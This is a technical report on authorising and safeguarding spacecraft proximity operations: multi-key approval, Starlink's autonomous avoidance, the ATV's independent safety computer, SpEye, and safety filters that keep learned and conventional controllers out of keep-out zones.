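Requiring any two of three keys is the wrong scheme for a station, even though it looks like a good compromise. If the ship's centre held two of the keys, it could grant itself entry without the station's agreement. Giving each centre two keys and requiring one from each lets either centre refuse entry and still allows for a lost key. The exact figures in the table matter less than the assumption that the keys are independent, and they are meaningless if all the keys are on one server.

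The spacecraft can count separate signatures, which is simple and leaves a record of who approved. Or the key holders can use a threshold signature, in which each has a share of one private key and enough of them together produce a single signature, so the spacecraft needs only one public key. In a proper threshold scheme, nobody assembles the whole private key. Cruder schemes assemble it to sign, and during that time the computer holding it can sign anything without the other holders.

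No public source appears to describe a spacecraft that requires k-of-n signatures before it manoeuvres. Operators publish little about how they authenticate commands, so this is weak evidence that none exists.

### Human approval and machine authority

The hold-point example assumes that people have time to decide, but Starlink's satellites usually manoeuvre without waiting for people to decide. In a filing to the US Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX (2026) reported 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres by its first-generation satellites and 142,015 by its second generation between December 2025 and May 2026. That is 207,152 in 182 days, or one every 76 seconds on average. If two people each spent ten minutes on every manoeuvre, about 16 people would have to be working at all times.

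SpaceX could probably afford that, but the reviews would achieve very little. The satellites move when the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, compared with an industry standard of 1 in 10,000. For manoeuvres at the threshold, reviewers would have to approve more than three million to prevent one collision, and few would still be reading carefully after the first thousand.

The number of manoeuvres is a poor measure of how crowded the orbits are, because lowering the threshold for manoeuvring produces more manoeuvres from the same traffic. The Space.com article *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* gives 148,696 manoeuvres for the previous reporting period. De Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, which covers an earlier filing, points out that SpaceX had lowered its threshold.

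SpaceX also agrees in advance with some operators about who will move, so the two companies don't need to talk before each encounter. When another satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, its operator usually has responsibility well ahead of the encounter, and SpaceX takes over closer to the time. If the other operator does nothing, a Starlink satellite can still move. This works because either company can avoid a collision alone, whereas entry to a keep-out zone should require both parties to agree.

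Speed is the best argument for granting authority in advance. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* describes a hypothetical early-warning satellite in a high orbit with seconds to evade an approaching threat. The article gives the obstacle as the "massive light-time delay" to the ground, which is an exaggeration, since a radio signal takes only about an eighth of a second to reach that orbit. But people do need minutes to understand a threat and get approval, and jamming may cut the link. The article proposes hardware limits on what the machine may do and a secure record of each decision for commanders to check afterwards.

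The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* argues that when software allocates communications and other services in a crisis, the rules written beforehand govern its decisions. It calls for records of what the system observed and how confident it was, which options it scored, and which version of the model was running. *Beyond do no harm*, an interview in the magazine of the space company Kratos, argues that a protective action should be legally valid without live approval if the system is certified to take it, and that the operator should not be able to disown the consequences.

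The case for fresh human approval is strongest at a keep-out zone, because an approach takes a vehicle towards danger and can usually wait, while an avoidance manoeuvre often can't. Only about a dozen spacecraft visit the International Space Station in a typical year, so a whole team can attend to each one. People may also notice hazards that the automatic checks don't cover, such as an astronaut working near the docking port.

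The Outer Space Treaty requires states to supervise their companies' space activities continuously. In Kratos' *Constellations podcast episode 239*, Jesus Bernal argues that this requirement made sense when a person checked in regularly, but not when thousands of satellites make decisions faster than anyone can review them. But the treaty does not say that a person must approve each manoeuvre, and a state could arguably supervise by approving the limits and auditing the results.

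Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, proposes an arrangement between these positions, separating the evidence about a possible collision from the decision about what to do, and both from the authority to do it. American practice already separates some of this work. NASA's collision avoidance handbook (2026) treats screening, risk assessment and mitigation as three steps. Military squadrons screen for close approaches, but operators must assess the risk themselves or pay someone else to do it.

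Under Oktenli's proposal, a satellite could make small, reversible corrections on its own within agreed limits. Larger moves, and those near protected regions, would need stronger evidence, coordination with others or fresh human approval. The satellite's authority would also shrink when its data became old or uncertain, when models gave conflicting results or when communication failed. Oktenli calls this "authority contraction". The satellite could still request new observations or carry out the safest response already approved for poor data, but running short of time would not give it more freedom.

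The mathematics of collision probability gives his proposal some support. For two objects with a combined radius $R$, a predicted miss distance $d$ and an equal uncertainty $\sigma$ in each direction across the encounter, the probability is roughly

$$P_c \approx \frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

as long as $R$ is much smaller than $\sigma$. Take $R$ as 10 metres and $d$ as 200 metres. If $\sigma$ is 100 metres, the probability is about 7 in 10,000, well above the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000. If the data get ten times worse and $\sigma$ rises to 1,000 metres, the probability falls to about 5 in 100,000 and no longer crosses that threshold. The satellites are no safer, but a simple threshold now treats them as if they were. A rule that responds to the quality of the data would catch this. SpaceX's lower threshold would catch it too, and would keep doing so until the uncertainty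 reached about 13 kilometres.

Authority contraction depends on the machine having an accurate estimate of the error in its data. SpaceX complains that some operators publish "overly optimistic" estimates of their own uncertainty, and a machine using such estimates would keep its full authority when that authority should be reduced. At a hold point, a separate device could compare readings from two sensors and withdraw permission if they disagree, without relying on the main controller's estimate of its own uncertainty.

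The proposal also needs a safe fallback action for the vehicle. At 250 metres from a station, the vehicle can wait or retreat. After the point of no return just before capture, it needs authority to finish even if its data get worse, and whoever grants the last "go" has to accept that in advance.

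## How does a separate safety computer take over from the main one?

The main computer has to bring a vehicle to a docking port, while the safety computer only has to detect that the approach has gone wrong and fly the vehicle away. Because the safety computer's task is much easier, engineers combine a complex controller with a simple monitor and a simple backup controller, which they call the Simplex architecture. The monitor compares the vehicle's motion with stored limits and switches control to the backup when the vehicle breaks one.

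The most complete example flown is Europe's Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), the 20-tonne cargo ship that docked with the International Space Station five times between 2008 and 2014.

### The ATV's computers

ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006) describes the main computer as three identical machines that ran the same software and monitored one another. Comparing their results could expose a broken machine, but not a bug that all three shared.

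The main system also had a program that monitored the ship's path, separate from the one that steered it. The two programs ran partly on the same hardware, so ESA added another layer, the Monitoring and Safing Unit. In ESA's *ATV* (2010), the astronaut Jean-François Clervoy, who advised the programme, compares the two programs to an aircraft's captain and co-pilot, and the unit to a flying instructor sitting behind them.

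RUAG Space built the unit in Sweden with its own computers, software, batteries, thrusters and sensors for monitoring the path. In 2006 Clervoy said it shared only propellant with the main system, and in 2010 he added the ship's structure. An ESA photograph shows the unit in the same equipment bay as the three main computers, where a fire or a piece of debris could have damaged them all.

The unit contained two identical computers. One was in charge, and the other monitored its health and could replace it. This protected against a broken processor, but protection against bugs had to come from how engineers wrote and tested the program.

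The whole arrangement had to meet NASA's two-failure rule. In *The ESA Automated Transfer Vehicle*, Beskow writes that under ESA's version of the rule, the ship kept all its functions after one failure and remained safe for the station after a second.

### The steps of a takeover

A takeover had four steps:

1. **Detection.** The unit constantly compared the ship's position and the main computer's performance with pre-programmed data. On the final approach, the ship had to keep to a set closing speed inside a corridor that ESA's *Final approach of ATV towards ISS* (2006) depicts as a funnel narrowing towards the station. De Pasquale, in *Atv Jules Verne*, gives the corridor as 4 degrees. If that is the angle from the centre line, the ship could stray about 17 metres to either side at a distance of 250 metres, and 1.4 metres at 20.
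2. **Isolation.** The unit cut off the normal control system, so that a faulty main computer could not keep firing thrusters against it.
3. **Escape.** The unit's lead computer started the collision avoidance manoeuvre, and its standby computer shut itself out so that only one machine was giving commands.
4. **Survival mode.** The unit turned the ship to point at the Sun, so that the solar panels would keep it powered until controllers could recover it.

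The escape pushed the ship backwards along its orbit at about 5.5 metres per second. By the usual linear equations, a ship pushed this way from just behind the station first backs away, then sinks and starts to catch up. About 19 minutes after the push, it passes roughly 7 kilometres below the station.

The unit itself, the control centre in Toulouse and the station's crew could each start the manoeuvre. The crew had no window with a view of the approaching ship, so they followed it on a video screen and could check its distance with Kurs, a Russian radar system.

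ESA's *Astronaut's role in mission control* lists four commands the crew could use. "Hold" stopped the ship, "retreat" sent it back to an earlier point and "escape" sent it away from the station. "Abort" had the same effect as "escape" but used independent software and hardware, in case the main computers failed completely. If something went wrong more than 20 metres out, the crew's main task was to report it, because controllers still had time to choose a response. Closer in, the crew could send the ship away themselves.

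### Why the unit's program was so small

ESA estimated that the ship's software had about a million lines of code, roughly half of them in the main computer. The safety computer's program had only 15,000 lines, which covered navigation, monitoring and the avoidance manoeuvre. It was shorter partly because a ship that is leaving can tolerate much larger errors than one that is docking. To dock, the main computer had to follow the station's slight swaying and line up the ship's nose with the port, while allowing for flexing solar panels and sloshing fuel.

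ESA also kept the program small so that engineers could test it more thoroughly. ESA grades its human-spaceflight software from D to A, and this was the first program it had put in category A, which is reserved for software that is the last means of saving the crew.

The program ran in fixed cycles of 100 milliseconds, and the same inputs always produced the same outputs, so engineers could repeat any test exactly. They modelled its logic in SCADE, a tool that let them see and verify how the parts fitted together. They also analysed the arithmetic line by line to make sure the calculations stayed stable, and ran the program on a computer similar to the one that would fly.

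The Danish company Rovsing tested the program independently of its developer, EADS Space Transportation. Besides ordinary tests, engineers ran stress tests designed only to break the software, concentrating on parts that code inspections had flagged as potentially critical. According to ESA, all the results confirmed that the software was robust.

ESA's engineer in charge of the unit said the tests reproduced "all possible conditions". This presumably means that they exercised all of the code under every kind of condition the engineers had thought of, since no tests could cover every combination of position, speed and orientation. Such tests would not reveal a hazard missing from the requirements.

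About a dozen specialists worked on the program from 2001 to March 2006. If they all worked full time, they produced about 250 lines of code per person per year. At that rate, the main computer's half a million lines would have taken 2,000 person-years.

### The 2008 demonstration and the five flights

The first ATV, Jules Verne, launched on 9 March 2008. ESA's *Jules Verne ready to demonstrate critical manoeuvre* describes a preliminary test four days later, in which controllers checked that the unit could command its own chain of equipment. De Pasquale adds that the thrusters fired only briefly.

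The full demonstration followed on 14 March, when the ship was more than 16,000 kilometres behind the station. The unit shut down the normal control system, turned the ship in less than 75 seconds, fired four thrusters for 200 seconds and pointed it at the Sun. Controllers switched the ship back to the main computer 98 minutes after the test began.

The test put the ship at risk. ESA's *Jules Verne demonstrates flawless Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre* (2008) acknowledges that the ship would have been very difficult to recover if a problem had occurred in survival mode. Clark's *European space freighter checks avoidance feature* (2008) notes that no other computer could have taken over from the unit. As expected, controllers also lost the normal data from the steering system during the manoeuvre, which limited what they could observe.

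The demonstration did not test automatic detection, because controllers started the manoeuvre with a command from Toulouse. Engineers partly made up for this during two practice approaches later that month, when they compared the main computer's navigation with other sources, including the unit. On the second approach, the ship came within 11 metres of the port before backing away. Engineers did not steer the 20-tonne ship out of its corridor to see whether the unit would react, because doing so near a crew would have been too dangerous.

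The unit apparently never had to take over in a real emergency. *Lessons Learned from the Phasing Stragety Design in the ATV Program*, by Martinez-Alcalde, Labourdette and colleagues, mentions the avoidance manoeuvre only as a planned demonstration on the first flight. The paper mostly covers the journey before the final approach, but it also describes the loops that ships flew to get back into position after leaving the station's vicinity, all of them planned. A real takeover near the station would probably have required an unplanned one.

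The main system had failures, but it dealt with them itself. Beskow reports that a faulty pressure sensor caused the loss of a complete propulsion chain during the fourth ship's rendezvous, and that the ship finished its approach with a different set of equipment. ESA's *Doing what ATV does best* (2014) says the fifth docked with "no need for any intervention".

The unit apparently made no unwanted takeovers in seven approaches (five dockings and two practice approaches). With so few approaches, the true rate could still be as high as one in three, at 95% confidence. These approaches also provide no evidence of how reliably the unit would have caught a real fault.

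### SpEye's on-board and ground systems

A more recent design applies the same pattern to a much smaller vehicle, the satellite in the Italian SpEye mission, which has the volume of eight 10-centimetre cubes. *Safety Concept of Proximity Operations in Low Earth Orbit* (Borelli, Gaias and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan in which the satellite leaves its carrier, inspects it and later approaches to within 10 metres of it.

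The on-board part of SpEye's safety system predicts where the satellite will go if it follows its plan and where it would go if control failed. The ground part later repeats the assessment with methods that need more computing power, and controllers can send new settings or recovery manoeuvres. For most of the mission, the on-board predictions must cover at least two ground contacts, one to report a problem and another to receive a response. If a collision could happen before controllers can help, the satellite acts on its own.

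The on-board program uses two checks. The simpler one ignores distance along the orbit and calculates whether the two craft will stay far enough apart vertically and sideways. The earlier AVANTI experiment used this method in flight. Borelli and colleagues simulated a two-day example in which the satellite had to stay at least 4 metres clear for 12 hours without control. Several points along the path failed the check because air drag affected the two craft differently and the uncertainty in their positions grew.

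This check does not work for the closest approach, when the path has to head towards the carrier. The program instead calculates the full three-dimensional range of positions the satellite might occupy, and flags the path as unsafe if that range comes too close to the keep-out zone.

The response depends on how much time is left. If the unpowered path is safe, the satellite can coast. If a collision is more than one orbit away, it can plan a firing that enlarges its loop around the carrier. In an emergency, it chooses the best of several manoeuvres that engineers calculated in advance. Close to the carrier, even the best of these may only make the satellite drift away, without restoring a safe vertical and sideways separation.

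SpEye's safeguard is much less independent than the ATV's. Borelli and colleagues describe safety software but no separate safety computer, and in real time the software uses the satellite's ordinary navigation. A navigation error would therefore corrupt the safety check too. Two other position estimates could reveal the error, but both arrive later. This simpler design is reasonable for a small satellite near its own uncrewed carrier, especially as much of the mission uses passively safe paths, but it would be a poor choice near a crewed station.

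### Sensors, switching and stored limits

Even a separate computer can't catch a wrong position if its sensors have the same error. For the last 250 metres, the ATV steered by videometers, which formed an image of laser light reflected from the station. The main system's monitoring program used telegoniometers, which sent out laser pulses and worked more like radar. The ATV had two of each. They used different wavelengths, but all four needed reflectors on the station.

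The third ATV docked safely in 2012, but its standby videometer picked up noise. According to *Europe’s ATV-4 prepares for launch amid contributions to future exploration* (2013), investigators concluded that a reflector was probably dirty or damaged, and spacewalkers replaced it in April 2013. A very dirty reflector could affect every laser sensor at once, however many computers process the readings. The crew's camera and radar did not need these reflectors, so they were a better check than a fifth laser sensor would have been.

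When two sensors disagree, the mismatch reveals a fault but not which sensor is wrong. A safety computer can move the ship away in either case, but a harmless disagreement could then end the approach, so its limits have to allow for normal errors. During Jules Verne's second practice approach, the main videometer differed from the other three laser sensors by 0.2 degrees, or nearly 90 centimetres at 250 metres. Wider limits avoid false alarms but let the ship stray further before the safety computer takes over. Engineers have mathematical methods for choosing when it should intervene.

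The switch between controllers can also fail. It may leave the main system connected, so that two computers fire thrusters against each other, or it may trip by mistake and shut down a healthy controller. The backup also has to cope with whatever state the ship is in when it takes over. In 2008 the ship was under control at that point, but a real fault might have left it spinning. A ship that spent 75 seconds turning before it braked would travel about 5 metres at 7 centimetres per second, a typical speed just before docking.

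The stored limits may need to change between flights. The station's orbit rose from about 335 kilometres for the first ATV to 415 for the fifth, which made each orbit about a minute and a half longer. Engineers would have had to revise any limit that depended on orbital timing. Controllers can adjust SpEye's safety settings during the mission, so they can correct a bad limit or introduce one by mistake. If engineers use the same wrong figure for a ship's mass to prepare both the main computer's plan and the safety computer's limits, the safety computer may not detect that the ship is heading into danger.

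## How are a learned controller's commands kept inside the limits?

Engineers can train a learned controller to avoid forbidden actions, or they can use run time assurance, also called a safety filter, to correct unsafe commands before they reach the thrusters. Training only makes violations rarer, while a filter can rule them out as long as its information about the vehicle is accurate enough.

### Penalties in training

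In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions in a simulator, gets a score for the results and adjusts its network to score higher. The simplest way to teach it to stay out of a keep-out zone is to deduct points for entering. The controller then tends to enter whenever it would gain more points than it loses.

Eddy, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*, trained one such controller at Stanford to dock a 12-tonne capsule with a simulated International Space Station. It lost 2 points for every second in which the capsule overlapped the station's structure and gained 1,000 for docking. On those two items alone, a capsule that spent 100 seconds inside the structure and then docked would finish 800 points ahead. The team had softened the penalty so that a collision no longer ended the run, one of several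 changes needed before the controller made any progress. It also had to rework the scoring at length to make the controller dock rather than loiter at a safe distance, which too harsh a penalty would encourage.

The study focused on a world model, a network that predicts what the capsule's camera and other sensors will detect after a given thruster command. A planner uses these predictions to compare 128 possible command sequences. It averages the sequences, giving the best ones more weight, then carries out the start of the averaged sequence and plans again.

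Press accounts give the world model a docking success rate of 53%, against 29% for reinforcement learning. Both figures are in the paper, but they count any run in which the capsule came within 1 metre of the port without touching the station, however fast it was moving and whichever way it was pointing. The full contact conditions also require a speed below 0.5 metres per second, an orientation within 5 degrees and a rotation below half a degree per second. Under those conditions the order reverses:

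| Result | World model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 m, no contact with the station (all eight ports) | 53% | 29% |
| Within 1 m, also slow and aligned (five ports used in training) | 13% | 36% |
| Within 0.1 m, also slow and aligned (same five ports) | 3% | 11% |
| Hit the station (same five ports) | 39% | 35% |
| Hit the station (three unfamiliar ports) | 60% | 36% |

The last row makes reinforcement learning look better than it was, because at two of the unfamiliar ports its capsule left the test area in 88% of runs, often without getting close enough to hit anything. Eddy and colleagues attribute much of the world model's poor final approach to a lack of tuning. That may be right, but the planner also planned only 64 steps ahead. If these are the simulator's steps of 0.05 seconds, it predicted only the next 3.2 seconds. The capsule needs 7.5 seconds to brake from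 1 metre per second, so the planner could commit it to a crash before the crash appeared in any prediction.

The world model was better at detecting unfamiliar scenes. Over 45 approaches, it distinguished those with and without an unexpected second capsule at the station 98% of the time. Such a warning could trigger an abort, but the team has not yet connected it to the planner.

### A limit on the average

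Another method fixes how often violations may happen. Carer and Abdin (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used it for a satellite that photographs another from a series of viewpoints. Their condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $T$ is the number of transfers between viewpoints in one inspection, $c_t$ is 1 if transfer $t$ enters the keep-out sphere and 0 if it does not, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted average. Training still relies on a penalty, but the penalty rises while the violation rate is above $\varepsilon$ and relaxes once the rate falls below it.

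The simulated target was a Galileo-class navigation satellite with a keep-out sphere of 30 metres radius, and the viewpoints were 50 metres out. The inspecting satellite had a typical position error of half a metre and an error of about 2% in each firing. With limits from 1% to 20%, the trained controllers entered the sphere in 0.5% to 13.3% of transfers, compared with about a third before training. They stayed within every limit tested, and tighter limits did not reduce coverage or increase fuel use.

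However, one inspection took 23 to 32 transfers on average. With the limit at 2%, the controllers entered the keep-out sphere in 0.47% of transfers and made about 25 transfers per inspection. If the violations are independent, the vehicle would enter the sphere at least once in roughly one inspection in nine, and in almost every inspection with the limit at 20%. Entering the sphere does not mean a collision, since the target is only 13 metres across, but even the 2% limit does not reliably keep the vehicle out.

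Carer and Abdin also compared their method with a simple planner that kept a fixed margin of 5 metres outside the sphere. The planner's violation rate was 1.14%, more than twice the learned controller's. They tested only one margin, and a wider one might have eliminated the difference. The learned controller's average violation rate depends on the errors in the simulator. If navigation is worse in orbit than it was in training, the rate can rise, and the controller has no separate mechanism to prevent this.

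Before each choice, their program removed every transfer whose planned firing exceeded the fuel limit, so the controller could not select one. They did not protect the keep-out sphere this way, because errors may take the actual path into the sphere even when the planned path clears it.

### Learned control in orbit

By late 2026 learned controllers had flown in orbit, but only where a mistake could do little damage. In May 2025 the US Naval Research Laboratory used reinforcement learning to control an Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies around inside the International Space Station. Stanford researchers have also flown an Astrobee with a network that supplied a first guess at each path. A conventional optimiser then refined the guess within its usual constraints. In October 2025 a neural network from the University of Würzburg turned InnoCube, a satellite about the size of a shoebox,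 to a commanded orientation.

None of these tests used a learned controller to guide a spacecraft near another spacecraft, and no published account appears to describe such a flight. Solo, a project of the American asteroid-mining company AstroForge, is still only a plan. The evidence on safety filters for learned controllers near other spacecraft therefore comes from simulations and laboratory tests.

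### The stopping rule

To judge a command, a filter has to predict where it would take the vehicle. Near a target in a circular orbit, engineers usually predict this with the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations:

$$\ddot{x} = 3n^2x + 2n\dot{y} + \frac{F_x}{m}, \qquad \ddot{y} = -2n\dot{x} + \frac{F_y}{m}, \qquad \ddot{z} = -n^2z + \frac{F_z}{m}.$$

$x$ is the vehicle's height above the target, $y$ its distance ahead along the orbit and $z$ its distance to the side. $F$ is thrust, $m$ is mass and $n$ is the rate at which the target circles the Earth. Each dot denotes a rate of change, so $\dot{x}$ is a speed and $\ddot{x}$ an acceleration. The $3n^2x$ term represents the upward acceleration of a vehicle that is above its target, and the two terms with $2n$ link vertical motion to motion along the orbit. The equations hold only while the distance between the two craft is small compared with their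 distance from the Earth's centre.

A filter has to keep the vehicle in the safe set, the states from which it can keep obeying the limits indefinitely. Engineers often describe this set with a function $h$ that gives the remaining margin and is positive inside the set and zero at the edge.

The simplest example is motion in a straight line without orbital forces. Suppose that a vehicle is $d = 100$ metres from a keep-out zone and can brake at $a = 0.01$ metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is $v^2/2a$, so its closing speed must satisfy

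$$v \le \sqrt{2ad} = \sqrt{2 \times 0.01 \times 100} \approx 1.41 \text{ metres per second}.$$

The margin is $h = \sqrt{2ad} - v$. Now suppose that the position could be wrong by $e = 10$ metres and that $\tau = 2$ seconds could pass before braking starts. The vehicle covers $v\tau$ during the delay, and the delay and the braking together have to fit into 90 metres:

$$v \le -a\tau + \sqrt{a^2\tau^2 + 2a(d-e)} \approx 1.32 \text{ metres per second}.$$

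This assumes the vehicle coasts during the delay. If a faulty controller accelerates it towards the zone for those two seconds, the limit drops to 1.30.

A filter that allows for bad sensors but assumes the thrusters deliver full braking misses a much larger danger. If the vehicle approaches at 1.32 metres per second and has only half the expected braking, then with the same position error and delay it stops about 87 metres inside the zone.

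### Four kinds of filter

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, divided filters according to how they determine what is safe and how they intervene. They measured the average computing time of each kind relative to the fastest:

| How the filter determines what is safe | How it intervenes | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|
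| A formula derived beforehand | Switches to a backup command | 1 |
| A formula derived beforehand | Makes the smallest safe adjustment | 3.25 |
| A simulated backup manoeuvre | Switches to a backup command | 11.3 |
| A simulated backup manoeuvre | Makes the smallest safe adjustment | 13.3 |

A formula such as the stopping rule is quick to check, but engineers often can't derive one for a complicated vehicle with many limits. The filter can instead simulate a backup manoeuvre repeatedly in flight. A proposed command is safe if the vehicle could still escape after carrying it out.

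A switching filter follows the Simplex pattern and replaces the controller's command with a backup command when the original would take the vehicle out of the safe set. Some filters return control as soon as the danger has passed. Others latch, as the ATV's safety computer did, and keep control until some condition is met or an operator intervenes.

A filter that makes the smallest safe adjustment solves a short optimisation problem at each step:

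$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h} \ge -\alpha h.$$

The controller outputs $u_{\text{des}}$, and the filter sends the thrusters $u_{\text{act}}$, the command closest to $u_{\text{des}}$ that meets the condition. The condition lets the margin $h$ shrink, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero. The positive number $\alpha$ sets how early the filter starts to intervene. Engineers call a function $h$ used this way a control barrier function.

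In the stopping example, with $\alpha$ at 0.1 per second and the vehicle 100 metres from the zone, the filter behaves as follows:

- At 1 metre per second, it passes any command that the thrusters can carry out.
- At 1.3 metres per second, it still allows acceleration towards the zone, but only up to 0.0022 metres per second squared.
- At 1.4 metres per second, it requires braking at 0.0085 or more.
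- At the limit of 1.41, it requires full braking at 0.01.

In the 2021 study, a conventional controller that ignored the limits flew a simulated 12-kilogram satellite towards its target from almost 10 kilometres away. All four filters kept the satellite within its speed limits. The filter that combined switching with a simulated backup manoeuvre "chattered", alternating rapidly between the two controllers, which could wear out real thrusters.

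The two filters that simulated a backup manoeuvre looked only 5 seconds ahead. This was enough because Dunlap and colleagues had chosen speed limits that the satellite could always stay within. Five seconds would be far too short for the vehicle in the stopping example, which needs 141 seconds to brake from 1.41 metres per second. The guarantee therefore depends on the length of the simulation, and a longer one takes more computing time.

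### Filtering a group of inspection satellites

Much of the later work comes from a research programme of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, designed a filter of the smallest-adjustment kind for several 12-kilogram satellites inspecting a target together. Its rule against hitting the target is the stopping rule with orbital forces included:

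$$v \le \sqrt{2a_{\max}(r - 10)},$$

where $v$ is the closing speed, $r$ is the distance between the two centres in metres, and 10 metres is the sum of their radii. One newton of thrust gives the satellite 0.083 metres per second squared. The filter subtracts the strongest opposing effect that orbital motion could have within a kilometre of the target, which leaves $a_{\max}$ at about 0.078.

The filter lets two inspectors approach each other faster because its design assumes that both will brake. This makes sense if both carry working filters, but it would be dangerous near a satellite that does not respond.

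Other rules limit speed and range, keep the cameras from pointing at the Sun and require passive safety. In one simulation, a deliberately aggressive controller drove five satellites towards the target and then commanded them to leave the permitted area. Filtering enforced every rule it covered, whether one central filter adjusted the commands for all five satellites or each satellite had its own filter.

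The team then ran 2,000 simulations of 500 seconds each from different safe starting points. The central filter succeeded in all of them, but the separate filters succeeded in only 90.95%. All the failures involved the rule against facing the Sun when one inspector looks at another. Each filter's design relied on its satellite being able to use full thrust to obey this rule, but a satellite with conflicting demands could not, and the other filters had no information about the conflict. Without that rule, the separate filters also succeeded in every simulation.

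The central filter's 2,000 successes imply, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 0.15% from similar starting points. But the main controller sent no commands in these runs, so they are much weaker evidence of how the filter would handle a bad controller. The passive-safety rule also covered only the next 500 seconds of unpowered flight. An orbit in this model takes about 102 minutes, so the filter could approve a path on which a dead satellite would hit the target one orbit later. The station's 24-hour rule is meant to prevent this.

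The fuel limit needed a different method, because a filter that has to brake the satellite can't also block fuel use. Dunlap and colleagues added a latching switch that sends the satellite into a natural loop around the target before the fuel allowance runs out. The loop keeps the satellite clear of the target without further thrust, although it may break some of the other rules.

### Noisy measurements in the drone laboratory

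The inspection simulations gave the filter exact positions and speeds. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, tested a similar filter by flying small drones inside a cage to imitate satellites. In the main tests, 1 metre in the laboratory represented 65 metres in space, and a motion-capture system measured each drone's position.

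In one test, a conventional controller commanded a path straight into the target. At first, the filter received only the position of a simulated satellite, which the drone followed. The filter stopped the simulated satellite 10 metres from the target, at the scale used for space. The drone crossed the boundary, and the filter could not correct it because it received no information about the drone.

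When the team gave the filter the drone's measured position and speed, both the drone and the simulated satellite crossed the boundary. They then settled close to it instead of continuing to the target, because once the margin is negative, the filter's condition requires it to increase, so the filter pushes the vehicle back. This might prevent a collision near a docking port with a few metres to spare, but it did not keep the vehicles out of the zone.

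The team also tested neural networks trained without safety limits. In the first test of a network with the filter, the filter often intervened to enforce the speed limits. The simulated satellite used less fuel but did not inspect every point on the target. When the network used measured positions, its thrust commands fluctuated rapidly and the drone drifted towards a wall. A second filter on board, designed around the drone's flight dynamics, turned it away.

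Dunlap and colleagues are too confident in concluding that minor improvements would make the filter safe in all scenarios. Filters that allow for measurement errors exist, but the team did not test one. Such a filter also needs a reliable upper limit on the error, and a camera blinded by sunlight may produce errors larger than any limit engineers set beforehand.

### Rotation, thrusters and conflicting limits

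The earlier inspection work assumed that a satellite always faced its target and could push in any direction. Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, added rotation to the model. Their simulated satellite turns by speeding up or slowing down internal wheels. Its six thrusters turn with its body, so the direction of a push depends on which way the satellite is facing.

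The filter applies nine rules, covering position, speed, orientation, temperature and power. These rules can conflict. For example, a satellite with a low battery may need to turn its solar panels towards the Sun when that would overheat another part. Designers can allow the filter to relax certain rules when no command satisfies all nine. The guarantee then covers only the other rules, so choosing which rules it can relax is a safety decision.

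The filter also assumes that each thruster can produce any force up to 1 newton. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that thrusters this strong usually fire in separate pulses, and suggest that future electric propulsion could provide continuous thrust. In the stopping example, if the filter commands 85% of full braking, an on-off thruster can provide only full braking or none at any moment. The filter could pulse the thruster to average 85%, but its margin would have to cover the error between pulses.

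Another part of the study ran the filter during training, and ran it more often than the network issued commands. The networks in the drone experiments had trained with one command every 10 seconds. A satellite moving at 1 metre per second covers 10 metres in that time, so a filter that runs only once per command could react too late. The filter also blocks dangerous commands during training, which matters if the training uses real hardware. But the network may then never be trained on the results of its own bad commands, and it could come to depend on the filter.

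### An imitation-trained controller on a microcontroller

Some controllers plan well but need too much computing time for a small spacecraft. In *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Meinert, Baldauf and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to copy the commands of one such controller. The controller respected the limits but took up to 125 milliseconds to choose a command on a desktop computer, and the vehicle needed a new command every 100 milliseconds. Training also penalised commands that would break a limit, and a filter corrected the network's commands in flight.

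The simulated mission followed ESA's guidelines for servicing satellites. The vehicle flew around a keep-out zone of 10 metres radius to a hold point 15 metres from the target, then entered the zone through a cone that extended 3 degrees to either side of its centre line. The cone left about half a metre of room on each side of the vehicle at the edge of the zone.

A network trained only to copy the planner left the cone when it flew without a filter, and it did not settle properly at the hold points. The complete system stayed within the limits and reached both points, on a slightly longer path than the planner's. The filter also kept a simple conventional controller safe, even though that controller knew nothing about the zone. However, the vehicle slid along the boundary and the filter had to correct it constantly, so good behaviour within the limits still depends on the controller.

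On a small commercial microcontroller, the network and the filter together took 28 milliseconds on average and 33 at most. These measurements are good evidence that the calculation fits into the available time, but they do not rule out a longer run. If the filter misses its deadline, the vehicle still needs a safe command.

The flight simulation included orbital disturbances that the linear equations leave out, so it tested the filter's model better than the earlier inspection simulations did. But Meinert and colleagues describe no navigation errors in it, and an error of 20 or 30 centimetres would matter because the margin at the edge of the zone is only half a metre.

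The filter enforces the keep-out sphere during the fly-around and the cone during the final approach, so it needs a signal showing which phase the vehicle is in. If the learned controller can signal the start of the final approach, it can remove the keep-out sphere by itself. The signal should come from the authorisation gate, along with the "go" to enter.

### Where the filters ran

None of these experiments put the spacecraft's filter on a separate safety computer or in a circuit. In the simulations, the filter was another program. On the microcontroller, it shared the chip with the network it was correcting, and Meinert and colleagues describe no partition between them, so this arrangement is at best the weakest of the three grades of separation. The drone's second filter ran on the drone, but it protected the laboratory equipment and was not part of the spacecraft design.

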